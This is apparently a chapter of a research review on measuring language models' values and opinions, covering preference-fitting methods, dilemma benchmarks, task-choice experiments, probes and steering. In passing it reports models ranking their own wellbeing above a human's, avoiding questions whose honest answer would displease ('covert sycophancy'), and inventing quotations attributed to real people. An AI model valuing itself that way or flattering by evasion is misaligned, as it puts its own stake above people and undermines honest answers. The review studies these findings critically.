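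It seems best to treat a text that argues for a requested side as compliance, and to look for a lean by comparing the texts written for each side. A text written for a neutral request shows the model's default in that task. That default counts as an opinion only if the model also takes the same side when it explains the issue and when someone asks what it thinks. On synthetic requests about climate change from neutral users, GPT 5.4 mini showed almost no lean in writing (−0.06), but its lean was −0.39 in information and −0.30 in opinions.

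## Measuring values through choices

A model can endorse both privacy and public safety without ranking them, whether in a written reply or on a rating scale. If it rates security and freedom both 6 out of 6, the ratings don't show which it would favour when the police want to read private messages. Centring the scores doesn't help, because the two values remain equal. Asking the model to choose between them forces a trade-off. It also leaves less room for socially desirable answers, because both options are usually things a decent person would want.

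The disadvantage is that a forced choice produces a winner even if the model has no preference. Khan and colleagues' findings on unstable answers are a reason to take this seriously.

Some studies present the model with a dilemma or give it a task to perform. Others use abstract comparisons, in which the model chooses between two values, such as privacy and protection, or between two states of the world.

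### From choices to a scale

To turn many choices into a ranking, researchers usually assume that each option has a position on a single scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that option A beats option B depends only on the difference between their scores $s$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The odds therefore multiply. If the model chooses A over B 70% of the time, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If it chooses B over C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5. The odds of it choosing A over C should then be 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, which is a probability of about 78%. If it chooses A over C only 50% of the time, the gap is 28 points. With 100 runs per pair, chance could produce a gap of about ten points, but not 28. No single scale fits these choices, perhaps because different considerations affect the model's choices in different pairs.

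A Thurstone model assumes instead that an option's value varies from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The option with the higher value on that occasion wins, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal variances, the example again gives about 78%. If each option has its own variance, the prediction can be anything from about 60% to nearly 100%. The Thurstone model is therefore harder to refute, but it can't produce 50% either.

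Elo ratings come from chess and use the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, with 400 points corresponding to odds of ten to one. In the example, A is 147 points above B, and B is 70 above C. The traditional procedure updates a rating $R$ after every contest:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + K\,(\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

Here the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the step size. The final ratings depend somewhat on the order of the contests, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the contests at once. Some researchers instead fit a Bradley-Terry model and then convert its scores to Elo points.

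All three methods will rank the options even if the choices were random, so researchers have to check how well the ranking predicts choices they didn't use to fit it.

### The case for coherent values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that large models have coherent values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used a procedure that selects the most informative pairs. They asked each question in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a Thurstone model, whose means they call utilities.

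The main evidence is that preferences became more orderly in larger models. A model's preferences are cyclic if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose between each pair at random, a quarter of all triples would be cyclic. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better as models grew, which partly answers the objection that researchers can fit a scale to almost anything.

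Larger models also treated gambles more consistently, in that the utility of a 50% chance of some outcome was closer to the average utility of the possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers also looked for these utilities in the models' internal activity.

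The most widely discussed results are the exchange rates. For a good $X$, such as lives saved in a certain country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

"Utility Engineering" calculated how many units of one good equal one unit of another in value to a model. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

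These ratios are less reliable than they seem because they depend heavily on the slope $a$. If two goods have the same slope, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$. With a difference of 0.46 between the $b$ terms, the rate is 1.6 when $a$ is 1 but 10 when $a$ is 0.2. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore produce an extreme ratio from a small preference between countries. The ranking of the countries may still be real and troubling, but a ratio of ten to one shouldn't be read as the model's considered judgment of how much the lives are worth relative to each other.

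Combining the two orders also makes a model that always answers "A" indistinguishable from an indifferent one, because both choose each outcome half the time.

### Varying one property at a time

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle in *Incoherent Values?* to test the claim of coherence. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing only one property. In an example from the web summary by the researchers' Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The worst version is a faint flicker of contentment, and the best is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

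100 of these seven-step "ladders" passed checks by people and by GPT-5.5. The researchers had 16 model configurations choose between every step and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. As the outcome improves, a coherent model should choose it over the same alternative at least as often as before. GLM-4.5 Hybrid failed this test when the alternative was saving one alligator from death. As the human's happiness grew, the model's chance of choosing it fell twice, between the third and fourth steps and between the sixth and seventh.

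Across all models, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves never fell. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, which suggests that the ladders were ordered correctly. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. They add that philosophers have long considered it easy to represent choices by a utility function, and that the real test is whether preferences extend to new cases.

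However, the test is demanding, because a curve fails if any of its six steps goes down. If the steps were independent, a chance of about 8% that each goes down would be enough to produce the 59.5%. Neighbouring points on a curve are also much closer together than most pairs of the original outcomes, so some errors are expected. A model can have a low rate of cycles among very different outcomes and still often misorder similar ones.

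A fall in how often the model chooses a step over the alligator is a cycle only if the majority switches sides. If the model chooses the fourth step over the alligator in 90% of runs and the fifth in 80%, it prefers both to the alligator, so there is no contradiction. Ajayi and colleagues report that most choices were close to unanimous, so many falls may be real reversals, but the 59.5% figure doesn't separate these from other falls.

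The measure also gives high scores to models that ignore the differences between steps. A program that always answers "A" would choose each step exactly half the time, so its flat curve would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average curve was notably flat, and only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1%, although 87.4% of its curves had such a trend. The researchers calculated its answers from token probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip in the curve would count as a failure.

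Ajayi and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They tested whether a step's position on the ladder helps to predict held-out choices, and it did for about 95% of ladders. They therefore accept that the models respond to the quality of an outcome, but they dispute that this response amounts to a consistent ordering.

Their results also challenge the claim that larger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, both with reasoning (74.3% against 58.6%) and without it (54.1% against 41.3%). Reasoning raised the score in five of the six models tested both ways, by as much as 33 points in GPT-5.4 Nano, but lowered it in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Flat curves also pass, so it is hard to tell which of these differences reflect coherence. The comparison between topics is even less certain, because the topics on which the models did worst, personal freedom and religion,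 had only three ladders and one ladder respectively.

Together, the two studies support the view that models rank very different outcomes fairly consistently, but not that the fitted utilities are precise enough for the exchange rates.

### Putting the conflict into a story

An abstract comparison of values leaves out the details of what is at stake, which often decide what people do. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore inferred values from the choices models made in dilemmas. They derived 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness, care and creativity, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. Their ranking method is called LitmusValues, and their collection of 3,000 dilemmas is called AIRiskDilemmas.

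In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and listed the values that support each action. If the tested model chooses to report the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over the opposing values, such as protection. The researchers used these wins and losses to calculate an Elo rating for each value.

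The leading models all ranked privacy first or second and placed creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. They differed on care, which was among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, a writing tutor told to grade only technique finds a hidden plea for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek alerted a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

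Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values was more important. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked directly but first in the dilemmas. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the evidence suggests that the rankings are unrelated rather than reversed.

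The researchers consider the dilemmas more reliable because the rankings from them agreed better across five contexts (such as healthcare) than the direct answers did across five wordings. But varying the context is a different test from varying the wording, and a ranking drawn from many dilemmas will be steadier simply because more errors cancel out.

The choices also may not reflect the values that Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned to them. Human raters checked 150 dilemmas and found that the values supported the actions well, with an average score of 4.25 on a five-point scale. This doesn't show that models chose the actions because of those values. A model might report the manipulated results because it has learned to follow procedures, and the choice would still count as a win for truthfulness.

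The ratings also depend on the stories. If the dilemmas about privacy tend to involve serious intrusions for small benefits, models will often choose privacy, regardless of its general importance. Consistent with this, privacy ranked on average 5.9 places higher when the choice affected a human than when it affected another AI.

The rankings seem to be related to some behavior outside the dilemmas. Across 28 models, a higher rating for privacy correlated with better results on HarmBench, a test of whether models assist with harmful requests (0.51), and a higher rating for care correlated with worse results (−0.48). Both correlations are moderate, and they may be partly due to families of similar models in the sample.

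#### Replying to a simulated user

In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) use a system called ConflictScope to generate situations in which two values from any given list conflict. Another language model then writes a message from a user in each situation, and the tested model replies in its own words. The researchers infer which value took priority from this reply instead of asking the model which action it would choose.

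One scenario in the slides by Liu and colleagues involves a 74-year-old nursing home resident with advanced pancreatic cancer who believes her condition is treatable. A researcher could use a multiple-choice question to ask a model whether an assistant should be honest with her or spare her distress. In ConflictScope, the assistant instead has to write a reply, which either informs her or doesn't. The user is fictional, but writing replies is what a chatbot ordinarily does.

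According to Mahajan and colleagues, models in ConflictScope moved from "protective" values toward "personal" ones when they could answer freely instead of choosing from fixed options. A ranking from multiple-choice dilemmas may therefore exaggerate how cautious a model is in conversation. However, Nottingham, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, objects in a review that some of the rankings contain only two or three values, which leaves little to compare.

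#### From a questionnaire to conflicts

The September 2026 study *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* tests ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and compares their ratings of Schwartz's portraits with their replies to 1,440 questions about conflicts between values. The researchers took 12 pairs of opposing values from Schwartz's circle, such as power and universalism, and wrote a public, a professional and a personal scenario for each pair.

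After centring the scores, the researchers subtracted each value's questionnaire score from its score in the conflicts. Benevolence and tradition rose in all ten models, by averages of 0.64 and 0.78 points on a six-point scale. Self-direction rose in eight. Conformity and power each fell in nine models, by averages of 0.99 and 0.38 points. Universalism fell by 0.53. The researchers describe this as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities.

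The changes are consistent in direction, but a general shift toward pragmatism is a less convincing explanation. Tradition and conformity are neighbours in Schwartz's circle, so they should rise and fall together, yet one had the largest increase and the other the largest decrease. The content of the scenarios may explain this better. For instance, respecting an elderly relative's customs is more appealing than obeying a pointless office rule. Repeating the comparison with new scenarios for the same 12 pairs would show how much the results depend on the scenarios used.

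Instructions also easily changed the models' priorities. The researchers asked the models to argue for one side of a conflict, for the other side, or for neither. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value's score was highest when the model had to argue for it and lowest when it had to argue against it. Like essays written on request, these scores mostly show that the models follow instructions.

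### When the model may stay neutral

Most of these studies make the model choose one option. Mahajan and colleagues varied the answer options, using 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from Chiu and colleagues. They ranked each model's values twice, once from its answers to abstract questions and once from its answers to the dilemmas. Both rankings left out neutral answers, in which the model said that both options were equally preferable or that it depended.

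| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher in general; from about 0.2 to 0.7 in Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative in many models |

The rise in the second row probably comes from removing arbitrary answers. Suppose a model clearly puts truthfulness above creativity but has no preference between truthfulness and justice. If it has to choose between truthfulness and justice, it may pick whichever comes first, and that pick counts as much toward the ranking as the clear preference does. If it can say that it depends, it can avoid the arbitrary pick and still express the clear preference. At least 48% of the answers to the abstract questions were neutral in every model, so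 the forced version must have contained many weak or arbitrary choices.

In the dilemmas, many models gave neutral answers so often that too few choices were left to rank their values reliably. If a model is neutral in 95% of 3,000 dilemmas, 150 choices remain. With one value on each side, each of the 16 values appears in about 19 comparisons, spread over the 15 other values. A ranking based on so few comparisons is mostly noise, which pulls its correlation with another ranking toward zero. Chance alone could explain the negative correlations, because the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 items typically falls between about -0.26 and 0.26.

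The remaining choices are also an unrepresentative sample. A model that usually says "it depends" will probably take a side only when one action is clearly worse. Its ranking of values then reflects which values happened to support the better action in those dilemmas.

The correlation of 0.7 leaves out the cases where the model expressed no preference, so it doesn't show that the model's abstract answers describe its behaviour well in general. The correlation near zero doesn't show that the model contradicts itself either, because the model mostly declined to express a preference.

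Whether to allow neutral answers depends on how the model will be used. A chatbot can tell a user that the right decision depends on the circumstances, so forcing a choice misrepresents the chatbot. An agent that discovers manipulated test results must either report them or leave them unreported, so it has no neutral option. In both cases, the share of neutral answers is itself a result. The researcher could also count a neutral answer as half a win for each side, or use an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that estimates how often ties occur. Mahajan and colleagues object that their correlation requires a complete ranking, which ties prevent. But a ranking with many ties better describes a model that treats many values as equal.

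The format also affects conclusions about capability. Among the 16 models with a score on Epoch's capability index, more capable models tended to have closer agreement between the rankings when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). The other two versions showed no clear relationship.

Mahajan and colleagues tried to close the gap by putting a model's own abstract ranking into the prompt before the dilemmas. This rarely improved agreement, and it reduced agreement in the Claude models. They report that Liu and colleagues had more success with shorter lists, with an improvement of about 23% for three values but only 4% for six. A single instruction to argue for one value is easy to follow, as the September 2026 study found, but a list of 16 priorities doesn't specify how to weigh a small gain in the first against a large loss in the fifth.

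### Choosing a task and doing it

Wang and colleagues compare their design, in which the model has to work on the task it picks, to experiments in economics in which participants receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. Their correction for position is an extra term $\alpha$ in a Bradley-Terry model, which stands for the advantage of coming first:

$$P(\text{first option wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2 + \alpha)}}$$

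A model's bias toward the first option can be very large. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between occupational tasks, this bias corresponded to odds of 257 to 1.

One experiment let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, like sorting words, than for creative ones, like writing metaphors. A general tendency to save tokens would affect both kinds of task, so it can't explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models, most clearly among those that always reason before answering.

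In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. To add 20 "leisure" questions, the researchers let models write about anything, then had Llama 3.3 70B write questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all other types, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements scored low in all 20 models.

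The preference for leisure may partly come from how the questions were written. Llama, a language model, wrote all the leisure questions, while people wrote the others. The researchers told Llama to imitate the casual style of real users, but a better control would be to have it write questions from ordinary answers about a subject such as computer repairs. If the models also preferred those to human questions on the same subject, leisure would not be the explanation.

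Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A high rating on this feature lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points compared with the baseline level, so it would win only about 14% of contests against an otherwise similar question. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user. That reading is plausible, but the models in the experiment could always choose another question. A model can't do that when a user asks whether their novel is any good, and it may then answer honestly. The ratings also came from the tested models, which often disagreed about which questions had the feature.

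The third experiment used descriptions of professional work from GDPval, a benchmark based on real occupations. Models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical tasks and to avoid those in real estate. They agreed less in how they ranked sectors (median correlation between two models of 0.53) than in how they ranked types of question (0.79).

These choices can also be used to test whether coherence grows with capability. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67), similar to what Mazeika and colleagues found. Excluding models with a strong bias toward the first or second option changed the correlation only slightly, to −0.60. On the occupational tasks, the same exclusion weakened it to −0.25, which could easily be chance. The trend seems real for the questions, but some of the apparent incoherence of weaker models comes from this position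 bias.

### What "revealed" covers

The disagreement over the word "revealed" runs through these studies too, and some that measure choices don't use it for their own results.

| Study | The model chooses between | What follows from the choice | How the study or others describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Two described states of the world | Nothing | Stated preferences |
| Ajayi and colleagues | A step on a ladder and a fixed alternative | Nothing | Preferences from forced choices |
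| Chiu and colleagues | Two actions in a dilemma | Nothing | Revealed preferences |
| Liu and colleagues | Ways of replying to a simulated user | The reply itself | A ranking of values, which Mahajan and colleagues count as revealed |
| The September 2026 study | Two values in a described conflict | Nothing | Value expression |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Two actions in a dilemma, or neither | Nothing | Revealed preferences |
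| Wang and colleagues | Two questions or tasks | The model answers or starts the task | Revealed preferences |

Even in the last row, the consequences are limited. The researchers cut off the occupational tasks after 300 tokens, although the prompt didn't mention this. More fundamentally, paying people what they choose works because they want the money, but it is unknown whether it matters to a model in any comparable way which task it does. Making the model do the task it chose removes the objection that the choice was hypothetical, but doesn't show that the outcome mattered to the model.

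Giving choices real consequences also limits what they can be about. An experiment can easily make a model convert temperatures, but it can't put the model in a real hospital with a real patient's secret. The design with the most direct consequences therefore measures preferences about work, which are very different from Schwartz's values. A reader commenting on Nottingham's review suspected that a model's strong preferences are about work, and that they will look more like a dislike of repetitive tasks than a ranking of privacy above justice. The results on tedious tasks fit that guess, but no study has yet compared preferences about work with preferences about values in the same models, with equally careful controls for position, wording and neutral answers.

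## Looking for opinions and values inside the network

Questionnaire answers, essays and choices of task are all outputs of a model. Researchers use internal probes to try to measure attitudes earlier, inside the model, where Ma and colleagues' definition places them. A model that declines to take a side on the retirement age might still process the arguments in a way that shows a lean toward one side.

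### How to build a probe

A model processes text in layers, usually a few dozen. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B), and every layer adds to these numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and thousands of simpler units called neurons. A researcher can record the activity at any of these points.

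If $x$ is the recorded list of numbers for a text, a linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = \theta^\top x + b$$

The researcher finds the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ by fitting the probe to texts with known labels. If the label is a position on a scale, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. If there are two classes, such as for and against, the probe converts $\hat{y}$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-\hat{y}})$. The weights also define a direction, and the further a text's activity lies along it, the higher the text scores. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activity for one class from the average for the other.

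A linear probe can be trained to tell texts for a higher retirement age from texts against it, using the network's activity at the last token of each text. With 4,096 weights and only 1,000 training texts, the probe can fit almost any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss, so the only meaningful test is its accuracy on new texts.

New texts about pensions are still an easy test, because the probe may have learned that opponents of the reform tend to mention builders and nurses. Topics that the training texts never covered, such as policing or immigration, are a harder test. The researcher should also run a control task, for example by repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels. This shows how high a score can get by luck, which matters particularly when researchers search hundreds of attention heads and report the best one.

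If a probe passes these tests, the information can be recovered from a weighted sum of the network's activity, but the network may never use it in its answers. And a model has to distinguish conservative texts from liberal ones to continue either kind well, so a probe can succeed even if the model favours neither side.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found that a probe could identify the party of a tweet's author much more accurately than the model itself could when asked. The probes used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe gave a Republican's tweet a higher score than a Democrat's in about 94% of random pairs. If the scores follow normal distributions, a simple cut-off would classify roughly 83% of the tweets correctly. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right only 64.4% of the time. Tam suggests that the extra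 information affects the model's tone and framing. But the probe also learned from thousands of labelled examples, which the model didn't have. If tweets by the same politician were in both the training and test sets, the probe could have learned to recognise individual politicians' habits.

Outsiders can probe only open models, so the studies described here mostly use small ones. Only developers can provide evidence about the inside of closed models.

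### Steering and ablation

To find out whether a direction affects the answers, researchers change the activity while the model is running. Steering adds the direction $v$ with some strength $\alpha$, and ablation removes whatever part of the activity lies along it (here $v$ has length 1):

$$x' = x + \alpha v \qquad\qquad x' = x - (v^\top x)\,v$$

Suppose a model agrees with raising the retirement age in 55 of 100 runs, and in 80 of 100 after steering toward the activity typical of conservative texts. The steering direction can then influence the answer. It may still play little part in ordinary answers, because strong steering can produce activity that no normal prompt would. Ablation comes closer to testing ordinary use because it only removes activity that is already present, but the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

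Both methods need controls. A push of the same size in a random direction should have less effect, answers to unrelated questions should stay the same, and the text should still make sense.

### Directions for political views

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) had three seven-billion-parameter models begin a statement as each of 552 US politicians, nearly all members of Congress. The prompt contained little besides the politician's name. For each attention head, the researchers trained a probe to predict the politician's position on a liberal-conservative scale that political scientists calculate from voting records.

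For politicians left out of the probe training, predictions from the best attention head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the politicians' real positions. Averaging the predictions of 32 heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. With shuffled labels, the correlation was about 0.15. Non-linear probes did hardly better than linear ones.

Much of this success could come from recognising parties. Suppose the two parties are equally large and every Democrat is to the left of every Republican, which is close to the truth. A probe that gets every party right but orders the members of each party at random then has a rank correlation of 0.75. With some ability to order them, the correlation is

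$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,\rho_{\text{within}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation inside each party. An overall score of 0.87 therefore corresponds to about 0.5 within parties. The probes seem to pick up more than party membership, but they place politicians within a party much less accurately than the headline figure suggests.

To test whether the models had only memorised the politicians' scores, Kim and colleagues applied the probes, without retraining, to 400 news outlets. They again had the models begin a statement in each outlet's name. The probes' predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant. This is a good test of generality because news outlets have no voting records in Congress. But the models were speaking for someone else in both cases, so the direction may describe the politics of whoever the model is imitating.

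The researchers then had the models write 1,134 short statements on nine issues, varying the steering strength and the number of heads steered. GPT-4o rated the slant of the statements, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters on a sample. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and less well on free speech and trust in science. At higher strengths, the text became incoherent.

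Interventions in the later layers had almost no effect, although the best probe for one of the models, Vicuna, was in layer 24 of 32. A high probe score is therefore a poor guide to where an intervention will work. One reason may be that a change in a late layer can affect only the few layers after it.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested whether a direction found in English also works in other languages. They gave seven models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, but probed and steered only Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the probes on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, and the probe on the best of the 1,024 attention heads classified texts with an accuracy of 0.90. They steered the model by applying the difference between the two classes' average activity to 256 heads at once.

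In English, steering moved the model's answers toward the intended side for all 11 paraphrases of the prompt. The English directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which is some evidence that they reflect more than English vocabulary. But steering also damaged the answers. At the main strength, the average number of unusable answers rose from 0.6 to 32.8 in Turkish when steering toward liberal views, and from 2.9 to 25.6 in Romanian when steering toward conservative ones. If the scoring counts unusable answers as zero, they pull the result toward the centre of the compass, which would look like successful steering to the right for a model that started on the left.

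Tam steered the same model on 150 prompts, many of them unfinished sentences, and reports example outputs rather than scores. The model wrote that "Medicare for All" would be fairer and more effective when steered to the left, and called it "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered to the right. It attributed the second phrase to a Republican congressman, but Tam could find no source for the quotation. The model invented many such quotations, usually attributing them to real people on the side it was steered toward. Its output opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam steered it.

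The invented quotations suggest that this direction encodes how partisans talk and whom they cite, along with their opinions, which is unsurprising because it comes from politicians' tweets. Removing the direction didn't make the model neutral. The text about Medicare for All still sounded conservative, and the text about Obamacare still sounded liberal. Tam offers several explanations, including that one direction captures only part of what the model encodes about partisanship.

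Tam also concludes that the model tailors its answers to the user's inferred politics. Tam's experiments changed the model's activity, not the user, so they don't test this conclusion. Törnberg and Schimmel's comparison of different askers is much more direct evidence.

### Neurons for values

In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for individual neurons related to Schwartz's four broad groups of values: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement. They used GPT-4o to write descriptions of people who hold a value and of people who hold its opposite, and 15,000 questions about everyday situations. They then gave the tested model a description and a question, and told it to forget who it was and immerse itself in the value described.

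For each neuron, the researchers calculated

$$\delta = p^{+} - p^{-}$$

where $p^{+}$ is the share of prompts describing the value in which the neuron was active, and $p^{-}$ is the share for the opposite value. A difference of at least three percentage points in either direction made it a value neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4% of the neurons qualified, and most of them were near the fifteenth layer.

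To test the neurons, the researchers amplified those associated with a value and suppressed those associated with its opposite. A model judge then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they expressed the value. Scores rose steadily as the number of edited neurons increased from 10 to 50. Editing the same number of random neurons, a control that steering studies need, made little difference. The method also beat three other ways of finding neurons in nearly every comparison. For openness to change in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 4.68, while the others scored between 4.20 and 4.42. These comparisons don't include the unedited model, so they rank the methods but don't show how much editing changed the scores.

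The random control is fairly convincing evidence that these neurons help the model write text that expresses a value. But they may have little to do with the values the model expresses by default, because the search compared one role with another. A neuron that helps the model play someone who loves novelty would pass every test in the study. Han and colleagues found that trained and prompted values rely on partly different components, which supports this concern.

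### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Researchers name the directions they find, but a direction may represent something broader than its name suggests. For example, a probe trained to distinguish texts that praise security from texts that attack it could be detecting approval of anything. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested for this kind of confusion in *Value Entanglement* by checking whether models represent moral, grammatical and economic value separately.

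One study used 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In people's ratings, morality and grammar were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B's ratings and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B's. Qwen gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. Grammatical errors hardly affected the moral ratings, so the influence ran mainly from morality to grammar. The large closed models didn't show this confusion.

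Another 68 sentences mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on the nurse's wrist. Qwen's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action, and much less with the price of the object. This result is harder to interpret because the models rated whole sentences, and a donated kidney arguably has more economic value than any watch. People rated only morality and grammar, so it is unclear whether they would have ignored the kidney when rating economic value.

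For the internal analysis, Cho and colleagues used separate examples to find a direction for each kind of value. The moral direction, for example, was the difference between the average activity for 48 good actions and for 48 bad ones. They checked that positions along it matched people's ratings of 464 other moral scenarios but not unrelated properties such as the sizes of animals. They then measured where the 68 sentences fell along each direction. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, positions on the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75. For moral and economic value, the correlation was 0.37 in layer 9 but −0.80 in layer 17, so a researcher who looked at only one layer could report overlap or opposition, depending on the layer.

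The intervention provides better evidence that the overlap matters. Ordinary ablation didn't work reliably in the researchers' checks, so they subtracted the moral component twice, which reverses it. In Qwen, this raised the correlation between economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 in the best layer and brought grammar ratings closer to people's. Ratings of unrelated properties didn't change. It isn't obvious why the reversal helps, since one might expect it to reverse the error too. Perhaps it offsets moral information that earlier layers have passed on.

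Base models showed the same internal overlap, so it doesn't depend on post-training. The researchers couldn't see the internal activity of closed models, so they tested embedding models from the GPT and Gemini families as a substitute. These models turn a text into a list of numbers, and they showed similar overlap.

Political directions can have the same problem. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that a single axis can confound different concepts, and they use several political dimensions instead. A left-right direction might, for example, mix views on taxes with views on authority. One remedy, suggested by the design of *Value Entanglement*, is to write texts that vary the two properties independently.

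### Knowing a view, playing a role and holding a view

Suppose a probe gives a "conservative" reading while a model processes a question about the retirement age. The direction the probe measures may encode knowledge of what conservatives say, the position of the speaker the model is imitating, or the model's own default position. In all three cases, a probe would be able to separate conservative texts from liberal ones and steering could change the model's answers, so neither result shows which of the three the direction encodes.

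An experiment could tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. In one condition, the model summarises a conservative's view without adopting it, and in another it answers as a conservative. In a third, the researcher trains the model further until its own answer on the retirement age reverses, then asks the question without assigning a role. The table shows whether the reading should change in each condition.

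| What the direction encodes | The model summarises a conservative's view | The model plays a conservative | Training reverses the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what conservatives say | Moves | Moves | Stays |
| The position of the current speaker | Stays | Moves | Moves |
| The model's own default, even during role play | Stays | Stays | Moves |

As a further check, the researcher could steer the model along the direction and ask it both whether the retirement age should rise and what most Republicans think about raising it. If the direction represents the model's own position, steering should change the first answer but not the second.

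Some evidence counts against reading these directions as the model's own opinion. Kim and colleagues show examples of essays that present both sides of an issue. As an essay turns from the benefits of immigration to the objections, the probe's reading shifts from liberal to conservative. The model's opinion presumably doesn't change halfway through, so this direction seems to follow the argument the model is writing at that point.

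Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, come closest to the full experiment. They trained probes for truth and for moral acceptability on uncontroversial statements, with no role in the prompt. They then applied the same probes to disputed claims, such as those about election fraud, while the model had either no role, a liberal role or a conservative role. The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, and they repeated the work on seven other open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

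When the model had no role, the probes classified most of the liberal claims as true or acceptable, which matched the model's answers. In the conservative role, the median probability that the liberal claims were true fell well below 50%. The moral probes' results changed even more. Depending on the probe, the median probability that a conservative moral stance was acceptable was 3 to 21% in the liberal role and 67 to 97% in the conservative one. The probes stayed accurate on uncontroversial statements, with one partial exception, so the roles hadn't simply made them unreliable.

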